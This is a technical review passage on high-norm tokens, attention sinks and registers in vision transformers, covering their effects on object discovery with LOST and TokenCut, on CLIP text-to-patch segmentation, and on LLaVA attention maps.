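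Setting the four entries to zero in one early layer cut the model's average accuracy on a set of question-answering tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their average values over 100 texts left it at 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these entries, but hardly on how they vary with the input.

Sun and colleagues trace this to attention. When a token has one or two enormous entries, they dominate it after layer normalization, so its key and value are nearly the same for every input. The key draws attention, and the value adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it. They call this an implicit attention bias, by analogy with the constant b in y = Wx + b.

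A sink might be useful to a model because the attention weights from a token have to add up to 1, even if a head has nothing useful to collect. Suppose, for example, that a head puts 0.9 on the sink and spreads 0.1 over the patches. If the sink is removed, the patches receive the full 1.0 and the head adds ten times as much of their content as before. Later layers did not learn to handle that increase, which is probably a large part of why deletion does so much harm. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that removing sinks completely makes language models worse, although weakening them moderately can help.

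Sun and colleagues found similar massive activations in the Large versions of the vision models CLIP and DINOv2, but none in the Large masked autoencoder. The activations occurred in fixed feature dimensions, but the patches containing them changed from image to image. In CLIP, setting the two largest activations to zero in layer 13, where they first appear, significantly reduced zero-shot accuracy. Replacing them with their average values reduced it negligibly.

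They also tested trained registers. In the giant DINOv2 with four registers, all the massive activations were in the third register. They then replaced all registers in DINOv2 models of four sizes with their averages over 10,000 images, after every layer. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points in any model. This is evidence against the idea that the model retrieves information about the image from its registers, at least for classification. The test does not show whether tasks that depend on individual patch tokens would suffer.

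Massive activations and attention sinks need not occur together, however. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) separated them in language models by changing where normalization takes place. The two usually occur together because the model normalizes before each attention and MLP step, as the standard vision transformer also does. Assuming that they occur together in a model that normalizes elsewhere would be risky.

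### Why unrelated outliers look alike

If a few coordinates hold most of a token's length, they also determine most of its direction. Take two invented high-norm tokens, A and B, from unrelated patches. Each has an entry of 480 at the same coordinate, and the remainder of each has a length of 140. The total length is 500 in both cases, since

480² + 140² = 230,400 + 19,600 = 250,000 = 500²

Let the two remainders be orthogonal, so that apart from the shared coordinate the tokens have nothing in common. Their cosine similarity is still

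cos(A, B) = (480 × 480 + 0) / (500 × 500) = 0.92

Now add an ordinary token C of norm 50, which has nothing at the shared coordinate and points exactly the same way as A's remainder. In content it could not match A better. But its cosine to A is only

cos(A, C) = (140 × 50) / (500 × 50) = 0.28

In a cosine map with A as the reference, B will therefore be bright and C dim.

A and B are less closely aligned than tokens in the giant DINOv2. They are almost 23 degrees apart, while Wang and colleagues measured an average of 5.5 degrees between photographs. If two tokens of norm 500 had orthogonal remainders and were 5.5 degrees apart, each remainder would have a length of only about 34.

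A similarity map can change depending on which layer it is taken from. If the learned scaling in the final layer normalization were 0.1 at the shared coordinate and 1 elsewhere, the 480 would shrink to 48 against a remainder of 140, and the cosine of A and B would fall to about 0.1. In the Large DINOv2, Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the later layers but not in the output of the last one, so a map from an intermediate layer of that model could contain false similarities that a map from the output doesn't.

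Register neurons fit well with Wang and colleagues' derivation of the shared direction from the weights alone, since the vectors wₙ are also weights. The derivation treats the network as if it received a single token, so the attention weights are all 1 and only matrices remain to be multiplied. Despite this drastic simplification, the resulting direction singles out the defective tokens, while a random direction does not. Wang and colleagues also capped how much the network's matrices can stretch a vector. This made the high norms smaller and less frequent, but too low a cap also appeared to corrupt the content of the other tokens. Nobody seems to have checked in a single model whether the direction from the weights, the vectors of the register neurons and the massive coordinates coincide.

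On this basis, they also repaired the giant DINOv2 without adding a token. They fine-tuned the stretching factors on 30,000 images, training each defective token to match a weighted average of the tokens around it. This took about six hours on one graphics processor. The linear segmentation score on ADE20k, a collection of annotated scenes, rose from 48.83 to 51.11, compared with 49.03 for the model trained with registers. With CAUSE, a method that segments images without labels, the score on the VOC2012 photographs rose from 55.8 to 62.9, compared with 48.9 for the register model. The register model comes from a separate training run, so registers may not be the reason for its low score.

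The repair makes maps smooth, but it was partly trained to do so. A token trained to match its neighbours will look right in the middle of a wall or a sky. If its patch contains a small object that the neighbouring patches don't, the map could be just as smooth and miss the object.

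## Register tokens and object discovery from patch similarity

Darcet and colleagues removed the high-norm patch tokens by retraining models with a few extra input tokens, called register tokens. Like the class token, each register token starts from a learned vector that is the same for every image. It joins the sequence right after the patch embedding and takes part in attention in every layer, like any other token. The model discards it after the last layer in both training and use, so no training objective uses its final state directly. The idea comes from the Memory Transformer, a 2020 translation model with similar extra tokens.

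Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of model with and without four registers, using the same recipe each time. They trained a Large DINOv2 and a Base DeiT-III on ImageNet-22k (a larger version of ImageNet) and a Base OpenCLIP on licensed pictures and captions from Shutterstock.

### What the registers changed

With registers, none of the three models had high-norm patch tokens at the output. In DINOv2, the high norms now appeared only in the registers. "Vision Transformers Need Registers" also trained Large DINOv2 models with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers to find out how many a model needs. One was enough to clear the visible artifacts from the attention maps and brought most of the benefit for segmentation and depth estimation. ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more registers.

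Registers add little computation. With 256 patches and a class token, four registers raise the number of tokens from 257 to 261, or by 1.6%, which is consistent with the reported increase in computation of less than 2%. Sixteen registers increase computation by about 6%.

The table shows how well a linear layer performed on top of each frozen model, without registers and with four. The segmentation score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. A lower depth score is better.

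| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20k segmentation | NYUd depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3 / 84.8 | 46.6 / 47.9 | 0.378 / 0.366 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 / 78.1 | 26.6 / 26.7 | 0.702 / 0.661 |
| DeiT-III | 84.7 / 84.7 | 38.9 / 39.1 | 0.511 / 0.512 |

Only DINOv2 improved on all three tasks, and its gains were small. As the position probe indicated, ordinary patch tokens hold about the same local information with or without registers. The error in reconstructing their pixels also barely changed, from 15.9 without registers to 16.0 with four. Any segmentation gain from registers therefore probably comes from the few patches that used to be high-norm.

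A linear segmentation layer labels each patch from that patch's own token, so one bad token spoils only that patch's label. If a method instead compares all patches with each other and gives a single answer for the image, one bad token can spoil the whole answer.

### How LOST finds an object

Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, introduced LOST, the method with which DINOv2 had done no better than models trained with labels. LOST needs one vector f for each patch and draws one box per image. For DINO they used the keys from the last attention layer, with the keys of all heads joined into one long vector. The method has five steps:

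1. Compute the Gram matrix, here with dot products, fₚ · f_q for every pair of patches.
2. Build a graph with an edge between two patches wherever their dot product is zero or more. The degree of a patch is its number of edges, counting one to itself.
3. Take the patch with the lowest degree as the seed.
4. From the 100 patches with the lowest degrees, keep those that have an edge to the seed. These form the set S, which includes the seed.
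5. Add a patch q to the mask if the sum of f_q · fₛ over all s in S is zero or more. Keep the connected part of the mask that contains the seed, and draw the tightest box around it.

Choosing the least connected patch as the seed assumes, first, that patches of an object correlate positively with each other and negatively with the background and, second, that the object covers less area than the background. If both hold, an object patch has fewer edges than a background patch. Siméoni and colleagues found that the keys of DINO fit the first assumption well. The second fails when an object fills most of the image, and the seed may then land on the background.

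The usual score is correct localization, or CorLoc, the percentage of images in which the box has a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with a labelled object box. On VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, LOST with the small DINO model scored 61.9. Without the expansion in step 4 it scored 38.3, because a single seed tends to pick out only the most distinctive part of an object.

### Where a high-norm token can mislead it

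Suppose an image has 256 patches, of which 60 show a dog and 196 show a wall. Six of the wall patches have high-norm tokens. The ordinary patches behave as LOST assumes, so dog patches have edges only to dog patches, and ordinary wall patches only to each other. The vectors of the six outliers all point in nearly the same direction, so they have edges to each other. Their edges to the other patches depend on how that direction relates to those patches' vectors.

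If the outliers have negative dot products with all other patches, each has a degree of 6, lower than the 60 of a dog patch, so the seed falls on the wall. Only the six outliers have an edge to the seed, so the expansion adds no part of the dog. Unless some of the outliers are neighbours, the final box covers one patch of wall.

If the outliers instead correlate with the dog and not with the wall, as tokens with whole-image content might, the outliers and the dog patches all have a degree of 66. The seed could then be an outlier or a dog patch, and even if it is a dog patch, the outliers enter S.

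The third case, in which the outliers correlate positively with every patch, is harmless. Each outlier has a degree of 256, so it cannot become the seed, and together the outliers raise every other patch's degree by six.

The lengths of the vectors haven't mattered so far, because the edges depend only on the sign of the dot product. They start to matter in step 5, which adds up the products themselves. Take a wall patch next to the dog, and let each of the 60 dog vectors in S contribute −1 to its sum. Suppose that the six outliers are also in S and correlate positively with this particular patch. At ordinary length they might contribute 1.5 each:

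60 × (−1) + 6 × 1.5 = −51

The patch stays out of the mask. If the outliers' vectors are ten times as long, the sum becomes

60 × (−1) + 6 × 15 = 30

and the patch joins the mask. If this happens at enough patches around the dog, the box becomes too large.

With keys, this can only happen if the outliers' keys are long too. Long tokens don't necessarily have long keys, because the model normalizes the tokens before it computes keys.

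LOST is also partly protected against stray peaks because it keeps only the part of the mask connected to the seed, which removes outliers far from the object. It can therefore produce a correct box from a map full of spots, so a high CorLoc does not by itself show that the similarity maps are clean.

### The scores with and without registers

The table gives CorLoc on VOC 2007 from the two papers that tested registers with LOST. The last column gives results after Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms of an already trained model into an untrained token.

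| Study | Model | No register | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcet and colleagues | DINOv2 | 35.3 | 55.4 | |
| Darcet and colleagues | DeiT-III | 11.7 | 27.1 | |
| Darcet and colleagues | OpenCLIP | 38.8 | 37.1 | |
| Jiang and colleagues | DINOv2 | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | OpenCLIP | 30.8 | | 30.9 |

Siméoni and colleagues list a score of 31.1 for EdgeBoxes, a 2014 method that proposes boxes from the edges in an image, and DINOv2 without registers scores barely higher. Registers add 20 points or more in both papers, and the gains are also large on two other image collections, VOC 2012 and COCO 20k.

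The test-time register provides the best evidence that the high-norm tokens cause much of the problem. A model with trained registers comes from a separate training run, so it could differ in other ways. The test-time register leaves the weights unchanged and changes only where the high norms occur, yet it raises the score by 21.6 points, compared with 24.0 for the trained registers.

DINOv2 with registers still scores below the original DINO's 61.9. This gap may not be due to artifacts. The DINO model is smaller and uses patches of 16 pixels instead of 14, and LOST seems to be sensitive to such differences. The same small DINO scores 55.5 with patches of 8 pixels.

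With registers, DeiT-III more than doubles its score but still does worse than EdgeBoxes. Siméoni and colleagues had already got 16.9 with an earlier DeiT model, also trained with labels. Training on class labels apparently doesn't produce patch vectors that separate objects from their background well, so removing the artifacts can fix only part of the problem. Nobody seems to have repeated this test independently. Baxevanakis and colleagues could not obtain versions of DeiT-III or OpenCLIP trained with registers.

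### Why OpenCLIP did not improve

Darcet and colleagues write that registers make all the models much more viable for object discovery, but their OpenCLIP model did worse with registers. Its score fell by only 1.7 points on VOC 2007, but by 3.1 points on COCO 20k. The COCO 20k drop is too large to be explained by the choice of images, since the set contains 19,817 of them, but it could be ordinary variation between two training runs.

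Registers remove OpenCLIP's high-norm tokens but don't improve its results with LOST, probably because of the choice of vector. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on the keys of DINOv2 but on the values of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. When they mapped OpenCLIP's similarity to the seed, the maps from keys and queries had clear spots in the background, but the map from values had none, even without registers. Jiang and colleagues found something similar in a different OpenCLIP model, where the values already filtered out most of the background noise.

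Darcet and colleagues suggest that the outliers lie in the null space of the value projection, the set of vectors that the value matrix maps to zero. The two invented tokens A and B from the previous section had a cosine similarity of 0.92 only because both had an entry of 480 at the same coordinate. If the value matrix ignores that coordinate and leaves the rest unchanged, their values have a cosine similarity of 0. The keys can keep the shared entry, so a map of keys would still show A and B as nearly identical.

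This would suit an attention sink, since a head that attends mostly to a token with a value close to zero adds almost nothing to the other tokens. However, the null-space explanation is based on visual inspection of maps, and Darcet and colleagues left a proper test for later. A simple start would be to multiply the output vectors of the register neurons by the value matrix of the last layer.

Neither the value matrix nor layer normalization can restore the local content that high-norm patches have lost, so a clean map of values doesn't mean that those patches have recovered it.

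The choice of vector affects results a great deal even in a model without artifacts. For the small DINO, Siméoni and colleagues got 61.9 with keys, 50.5 with values and 30.8 with queries. This 31-point range is larger than any gain from registers in the table. Someone who had tried LOST on DINO with only queries might have concluded that DINO patches contain little information about objects.

### Choices that affect the scores

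Both papers changed LOST by adding a constant to the Gram matrix. Two patches then have an edge if

fₚ · f_q + b ≥ 0

Darcet and colleagues set b by hand because vectors from different models may be scaled or centred differently. Some such correction is probably necessary. If all the vectors in a model share a large common component, nearly every dot product is positive, so every patch has almost the same degree and the choice of seed becomes arbitrary.

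As a side effect, the constant makes the edges depend on vector length. With b = −20, two ordinary vectors of length 5 with a cosine of 0.6 have a dot product of 15 and get no edge. A vector of length 50 with a cosine of 0.1 to one of them has a dot product of 25 and gets an edge. A long vector can therefore get edges to patches it hardly resembles.

A constant set by hand also makes small differences hard to interpret. The best value for a model with registers may not be the best for one without, so part of a gap can come from how well the constant was tuned for each model. Differences in tuning could easily explain the 1.7 points that OpenCLIP lost, but they are unlikely to explain 20 points in two separate papers. Tuning the constant by comparing scores would also make some use of the labels that the method is supposed to do without.

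Jiang and colleagues also tried keys, queries and values from each of the last four layers and reported the best of the twelve results. Choosing the best result raises all the scores somewhat, and the best layer and vector type may differ between models. But it makes the failure of the unedited DINOv2 more convincing, since none of the twelve options got it above 32.2. All four layers come after layer 17, where the high norms first appear in this model. Running LOST on keys from an earlier layer would show whether it does better before the outliers form.

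For OpenCLIP, reporting only the best result may hide an improvement. If the values already gave the best score without a register, a cleaner map of keys would change the reported score only if it scored higher than the values. The best score barely changed, from 30.8 to 30.9, but the keys may still have improved. Jiang and colleagues show example maps for OpenCLIP that become more focused on the object with a register.

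Picking the best configuration has since become common practice. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) follows the same procedure of three vector types and four layers, and *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) reports the best score over its encoder's blocks and several noise levels. Siméoni and colleagues had already done something similar for a baseline that draws a box from DINO's attention map. They reported the best of six attention heads, which scored 45.8, while the worst scored 21.6. Without labelled boxes, a user would not know which head to choose.

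### A second method with fixed keys

*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this kind of selection by using the keys of the last layer for every model. It also replaces LOST with TokenCut, which builds a graph from cosine similarities and splits the patches into two groups with few edges between them. The table shows the resulting CorLoc on VOC 2007.

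| DINOv2 size | No register | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40.7 | 43.3 | |
| Base | 47.7 | 49.0 | |
| Large | 46.4 | 58.9 | 49.2 |

Trained registers help the Large model far more than the other two. We would expect this if registers work by removing high-norm tokens, since Darcet and colleagues found no separate group of high-norm tokens in DINOv2 models smaller than Large.

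The test-time register does much worse than it did with LOST, adding 2.8 points while trained registers add 12.5. Either the edit leaves something behind in the last layer's keys, or much of the trained model's advantage comes from other differences between the two training runs. The two kinds of register were almost equal with LOST, but Jiang and colleagues could choose a different layer and vector for each. Running TokenCut on the same twelve layer and vector options would help separate these explanations.

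Scores also depend on the discovery method. Without registers, DINOv2 Large scores 46.4 with TokenCut and 32.2 with LOST. TokenCut divides the patches into two groups and compares the edges between them with the total number of edges in each, which penalizes splitting off a handful of patches. It also uses cosine similarity, which removes any effect of key length. LOST looks for patches with few edges, and a small group of outliers can easily qualify.

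High-norm tokens can't be the whole reason DINOv2 is worse than DINO at finding objects. Even with TokenCut, the small and Base DINOv2 models do badly, although they have no separate group of high-norm tokens. The small and Base DINO models score 68.5 and 68.7.

Lin and colleagues looked for another cause by giving the models images of white noise, which have no objects or spatial structure. DINOv2's keys still formed regular patterns across the grid along a few directions. In the Base model, 8% of the directions held 53% of the variance of the keys on real photographs. Two patches could therefore have similar keys because of their positions in a pattern that the model had added.

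They then scaled these directions down to the level of the others, without training. This raised the score of DINOv2 Large from 46.4 to 65.5 and that of DINOv2 Small from 40.7 to 63.4. Scaling down randomly chosen directions in the Base model did not help, so the choice of directions matters. Unlike a high-norm token, the pattern affects patches all over the image.

Registers appear to weaken the pattern without removing it. Lin and colleagues measured how much of the keys' response to noise stays the same from one noise image to the next. The share was 0.78 for the Large DINOv2, 0.56 for the version with registers and at most 0.24 for DINO. How much the correction affects object discovery again depends on which vectors are used. When they ran TokenCut on the small DINOv2's output tokens instead of its keys, it scored 51.7 before the correction and 53.5 after.

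## Locating named concepts in CLIP by text-to-patch similarity

LOST and TokenCut find a region without naming it. With CLIP, a researcher can search an image for a named concept. The researcher puts the name into a short phrase, such as "a photo of a flamingo", and colours each patch by the cosine similarity between its projected token and the phrase's vector.

To segment an image, researchers do this for several phrases and label each patch with the phrase that scores highest there, as *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) describes. A labelled map can be right where a map for one phrase is wrong. Take two invented patches:

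| Patch | Cosine to "dog" | Cosine to "wall" |
|---|---|---|
| On the dog | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| On the wall | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Both patches get the right label, but the map for "dog" peaks on the wall. Published segmentation scores come from labelled maps, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the brightest patch for a single phrase lies on the object.

Similarity maps for a single phrase often don't show how small the differences between patches are. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rescale each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. After rescaling, every map has a bright spot, even if the concept isn't in the image, and a map with cosines from 0.20 to 0.22 shows as much contrast as one with cosines from 0.10 to 0.30.

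### What CLIP's training leaves open

CLIP's training compares only the class token with text, so replacing all the final patch tokens with random numbers during training would not change the loss.

Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, make a related point about the last attention step. The only query that training uses there is the one that summarizes the whole image. The patches' keys and values do affect the result, because the class token collects

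Σᵢ aᵢ F(vᵢ)

where aᵢ is its attention weight on patch i, vᵢ is the patch's value and F is the linear layer that ends the attention step. Zhou, Loy and Dai therefore used F(vᵢ) as the vector for patch i and discarded the queries and keys. They call this method MaskCLIP. On PASCAL Context, a set of photographs with 59 labelled classes, it raised the segmentation score of the Base model from 9.0 to 21.7.

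These are the same kind of vectors that gave OpenCLIP clean maps in object discovery. But training doesn't oblige them to match their own patches either, because it rewards the sum. Suppose a dog patch and a wall patch each have a weight of 0.5, and their vectors contribute 0.9 and 0.1 to the score for "dog":

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

If the two vectors swap positions, the sum is still 0.5. MaskCLIP presumably works as well as it does because much of a patch's content stays at its own position anyway.

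### Searching for a flamingo

In *SCLIP*, Wang, Mei and Yuille (2023) give an example in which CLIP finds the right concepts but puts them in the wrong places. They computed text-to-patch similarity for a photograph of a flamingo, water and land, using ten phrases that included those three and distractors such as "sky", "building" and "person". Most of the highest-scoring labels named things in the picture, but CLIP labelled the water and land patches "flamingo" and the bird "water".

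High-norm tokens can't explain this mistake, since they would affect only a few per cent of the patches. Wang, Mei and Yuille suspected the attention step instead. They drew last-layer attention maps for four patches in each of several images, and the four maps were often very similar. Patches that attend to the same places all receive nearly the same summary of the image.

That would explain why the right words come up, but not obviously why they are swapped. A summary that every patch receives can't by itself make the water patches match "flamingo" and the bird patches match "water". The difference may come from what each patch token held before the last attention step, content that training never aligned directly with text. Nobody seems to have tested this on the flamingo image.

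The shared summary explains another failure better. *Self-Calibrated CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows an image in which the unmodified model labels every patch "dog".

### Maps that highlight the background

Single-phrase maps also tend to be brighter on the background than on the object. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) reported this and attributed it to the step that pools the patches into one vector. Li and colleagues then measured the effect as the average score on the object minus the average score on the background, after rescaling. A perfect map would score 100% and a uniform map 0%.

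Five CLIP models had negative scores on all four image collections tested. On VOC 2012, the Base model with 16-pixel patches scored −19.9%, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network that OpenAI also trained as a CLIP image encoder, scored −27.9%.

These maps contain information about where the object is, but with the wrong sign. Li and colleagues also list a "reversed" CLIP from the 2022 paper. With ResNet-50, its contrast on VOC 2012 is +27.9%, exactly what swapping bright and dark in the original map would give, and its overlap with the true object regions is 41.2%, compared with 17.8% for the original map.

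High-norm tokens would push a map in this direction, because they usually lie in plain background and contain information about the whole image, but they are unlikely to be the main reason. In an image with 140 background patches, ten outliers can raise the background average by at most 10/140, or about 7 percentage points. ResNets also have the problem, even though they lack such tokens. Bai and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the patch vectors of three ResNet CLIP models and found values within about 3 of zero, whereas some tokens in vision transformers lay at 100 to 1,000.

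Li and colleagues also found small bright spots in places unrelated to the phrase, and high-norm tokens are a more likely cause of this second problem. The spots appeared in much the same places when the text was an empty string. High-norm tokens point in nearly the same direction whatever their patches show, so they could well produce spots that hardly depend on the phrase. But Li and colleagues saw noisy spots in ResNets too, so high-norm tokens can't account for all of them.

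Their remedy is to subtract, at each patch, what the scores for all phrases have in common. With a plain average, the invented dog patch gets 0.25 − 0.225 = 0.025 for "dog" and the wall patch gets 0.30 − 0.305 = −0.005, so the map now peaks on the dog. Both patches keep their labels, so this correction can repair a single-phrase map without changing the segmentation score.

### Correcting the maps without retraining

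Subtracting the common part raised the contrast between object and background on PASCAL Context only slightly, from 31.2% to 34.3%. Changing the last attention step alone had already raised it from −16.7% to 29.1%.

Li and colleagues argue that attention connects unrelated regions because queries and keys come from different learned matrices. Their method, CLIP Surgery, compares values with values instead, so each patch attends mostly to itself and to patches with similar content. CLIP Surgery adds up these attention outputs from several layers in a separate path that leaves out the MLPs.

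Wang, Mei and Yuille use the queries and keys, but compare each kind only with itself:

Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · qⱼ / √d) + softmaxⱼ(kᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Softmax here converts scores into weights, as in ordinary attention. With this change in the last layer, the average score over eight benchmarks rose from 14.1 to 38.2.

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ClearCLIP*, blame the residual connection, which carries each token past the attention step unchanged and adds it to the attention output. They segmented COCO-Stuff, a dataset that labels both objects and materials such as grass or water, using the last layer's sum and then each of its two parts separately. The sum scored 4.4, the attention output alone scored 11.6, and the residual alone scored 0.01.

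They attribute this to a few very large entries that dominate the residual part and make different patches point in similar directions. This matches the massive activations described earlier. However, a single high-norm token could produce two of their supporting statistics, the largest entry across all tokens and an entropy that such an entry would dominate. The score of 0.01 is stronger evidence, because it means that the ordinary patches also got wrong labels.

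Lan and colleagues removed the residual connection and the MLP from the last layer and compared queries with queries. Their results for the Base model, averaged over five collections, show how the changes combine:

| Last layer | Original attention | Query-to-query attention |
|---|---|---|
| With residual connection and MLP | 12.6 | 27.3 |
| Without either | 27.6 | 37.5 |

Each change alone adds about 15 points, but together they add 25 rather than 30, so their effects partly overlap. Changing only the attention doesn't work in the Large model, where the residual part has a much larger norm. When the residual connection and the MLP are also removed, the model's score rises from 5.4 to 34.5.

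Bai and colleagues re-evaluated these methods under a common protocol and added their own, which replaces outlying tokens and uses patch similarities from the middle layers to correct the later ones. All scores below are for the Base model on COCO-Stuff, where unmodified CLIP scores 5.7.

| Method | Suspected cause | Main change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskCLIP | Patch queries without training | Each patch uses only its own value | 16.9 |
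| CLIP Surgery | Attention between unrelated regions | Value-to-value attention | 22.2 |
| SCLIP | Similar attention from every patch | Query-to-query and key-to-key attention | 22.7 |
| ClearCLIP | Residual connection | New attention, no residual connection or MLP | 24.0 |
| Self-Calibrated CLIP | Outlying tokens and their effect on others | Token replacement and middle-layer similarities | 26.6 |

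The proposed causes differ more than the fixes, which all make a patch's final vector depend more on the patch itself and on similar patches. A higher score is therefore weak evidence for the specific cause proposed in a paper.

### How much the high-norm tokens contribute

Bai and colleagues tested token replacement separately. Their baseline used SCLIP's attention in the last layer and removed that layer's residual connection and MLP. Just before this layer, an outlier-detection algorithm selected ten patch tokens per image, about 5% of the grid. They replaced each with the average of its non-outlier neighbours. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 36.7 to 37.9.

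Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, got a smaller gain from nearly the same experiment. They selected tokens whose length is concentrated in a few entries, using

H(x) = (√D − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖) / (√D − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. H is 1 if a token has a single non-zero entry and 0 if all its entries are equally large. Multiplying the token by ten doesn't change H, so the rule detects massive activations rather than length as such. Replacing these tokens raised the average over four benchmarks from 27.5 to 28.0. When they had already applied their two other corrections, which strengthen information from earlier layers, it added only 0.3.

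The changes to the last layer raise the score far more than replacing the ten tokens does. On VOC 2012 with a background class, Bai and colleagues report 20.8 for unmodified CLIP and 58.2 for their starting point, which includes the last-layer changes, a gain of 37.4 points. Replacing the ten tokens added another 2.1 points, bringing the score to 60.3.

Even these 2.1 points may come partly from smoothing rather than from removing bad content. Averaging neighbouring tokens will usually give a patch the same label as the region around it, which is often correct. Replacing ten randomly chosen normal tokens with the average of their neighbours would show how much of the gain comes from smoothing. The choice of replacement clearly matters, since using the average of all normal tokens in the image lowered Bai and colleagues' average score to 36.1, below the starting point. *Target Refocusing via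 Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) also found that masking or clamping the outliers made segmentation worse, while replacing them with a mean or median of their neighbours made it better.

However, these experiments could underestimate the harm from high-norm tokens. All three papers started with a model whose last layer already had new attention, which reduces the outliers' influence on other patches. In the unmodified model, patches attend heavily to the outliers, so some of the 37.4 points may come from stopping this. Replacing the tokens in an otherwise unmodified CLIP would help separate the two effects.

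Ordinary patches also attend to the outliers for several layers before the last one. Bai and colleagues tested how well the cosine similarity of two patches predicts whether they belong to the same category. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, CLIP's middle layers scored 0.76, close to DINO's 0.77, but its last layer scored only 0.66. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu attribute part of this decline to the outliers.

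Removing the tokens earlier damages the model, so it doesn't settle the question. When Bai and colleagues began removing them at layer 9 instead of layer 12, the VOC 2012 score fell to 8.1. This is probably the same effect that Jiang and colleagues saw when they switched off register neurons, since later layers need a token to attend to.

ResNets again provide the best evidence that maps can be bad without high-norm tokens. Bai and colleagues report that ResNet-50 averages 17.2 over five benchmarks, and that replacing its most unusual tokens didn't change the average. The unmodified Base vision transformer averages 16.8 on the same five. The comparison isn't exact, since ResNet-50 has a different architecture and a coarser grid, but a model without these outliers can do just as badly.

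The effect of the missing patch-level training signal is harder to estimate, because removing this cause would require retraining CLIP. It also overlaps with the other two causes, since without a patch-level objective, nothing penalizes the model for mixing content across patches or using some of them as storage. The gap that remains after the corrections gives a rough indication. Self-Calibrated CLIP scores 40.1 on PASCAL Context, while a vision transformer that Zhou, Loy and Dai trained with pixel labels scores 54.5. The two models differ in their initial training and evaluation settings, so the 14-point gap can't be attributed to the missing signal alone.

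### CLIP models with registers

There seems to be no published test of text-to-patch maps from a CLIP model trained with registers. Darcet and colleagues trained an OpenCLIP with four registers, but they tested its patches with a trained linear layer and with LOST, neither of which uses text. OpenCLIP's Point-in-Box scores don't test these maps either, since they come from comparing patches with the class token.

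Bai and colleagues applied their corrections to a standard OpenCLIP, and its average score rose from 35.4 to 39.7. They found outlying tokens in that model and in three other families of vision-language transformers. These findings show that the problem is common, but not whether registers would solve it.

Registers would probably remove spots that appear for every phrase. They could also help more than token replacement does, because ordinary patches would no longer attend to outlying patches in the middle layers. But the training objective still wouldn't compare patches with text, and the ResNet results suggest that much of the background highlighting would remain.

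Checking this with test-time registers takes less compute than training a new model. One could add a test-time register to the Base OpenCLIP and compare its text-to-patch maps before and after, once with the original last layer and once with SCLIP's attention. Measuring both the segmentation score and the contrast between object and background would show whether any improvement affects the labels, the single-phrase maps, or both.

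## Attention from a language model to image patches in LLaVA

LLaVA is a family of open models that answer written questions about images. It joins a CLIP vision encoder to a language model, so CLIP's high-norm patch tokens become part of the language model's input. Many users read the language model's attention to the patches as a record of which parts of the image it used.

In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder divides a 336 × 336 image into 24 × 24 patches. A small two-layer network, the projector, then converts each patch token into a vector of the size that the language model uses for words:

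uᵢ = P(xᵢ)

The projector works on each token separately, so each of the 576 resulting vectors, called visual tokens, still corresponds to one patch. The class token is not among them. The language model receives fixed instructions, then the visual tokens, then the question, and generates its answer one token at a time.

To draw the map, a user takes the token t that gives the answer and averages its attention weights to each patch i over all L layers and H heads:

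a(i) = (1 / LH) Σₗ Σₕ Aₜᵢ(l, h)

The question changes this map but not the visual tokens, because the image comes before the question and each token in the language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

### High-norm tokens from the encoder

In example images from LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, Jiang and colleagues found that patches with high norms in the encoder also appeared as peaks in the language model's attention map. They identified 100 register neurons among the encoder's roughly 100,000. After they moved the high norms into a test-time register, the peaks disappeared from the example maps.

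The average score over eight benchmarks was 46.2 before and after the edit, and no single benchmark changed by more than 0.8 points. The language model never received the register, so it reached the score after the edit without any information the register held.

The claim that the maps became more interpretable rests on the example images. In one, the question was about the man closest to the camera, and Jiang and colleagues interpret the cleaned map as showing that the model had located the wrong man. That may be right, but they did not test it, for example by deleting the patches on that man. The benchmark scores show that the edit did little harm, but they can't confirm this interpretation, because they would also have stayed the same if the model's answers had nothing to do with the bright patches.

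Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, measured how strong these peaks are. In LLaVA-7B's encoder, most patch tokens had norms below 60, and typically three to five per image had norms above 100. Over 1,000 image-question pairs, a high-norm token received 1.13% of the attention on average and an ordinary visual token 0.15%, so the peaks are about seven times as bright as a typical patch. Most of the attention still goes to the rest of the image, because at these averages 570 ordinary tokens together get about 87% and four high-norm tokens about 4.5%.

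### Sinks that form in the language model

A test-time register in the encoder probably can't remove every stray peak, because the language model also produces attention sinks. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave high attention to the same irrelevant patches whether it was processing the word "knife" or "cup".

The visual tokens at these patches had massive activations at coordinates 1415 and 2533. Those are the coordinates at which the underlying language model, LLaMA2-7B, has massive activations for text alone. Kang and colleagues identify such sinks with

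φ(x) = max(|x₁₄₁₅|, |x₂₅₃₃|) / √(Σ x_d² / D)

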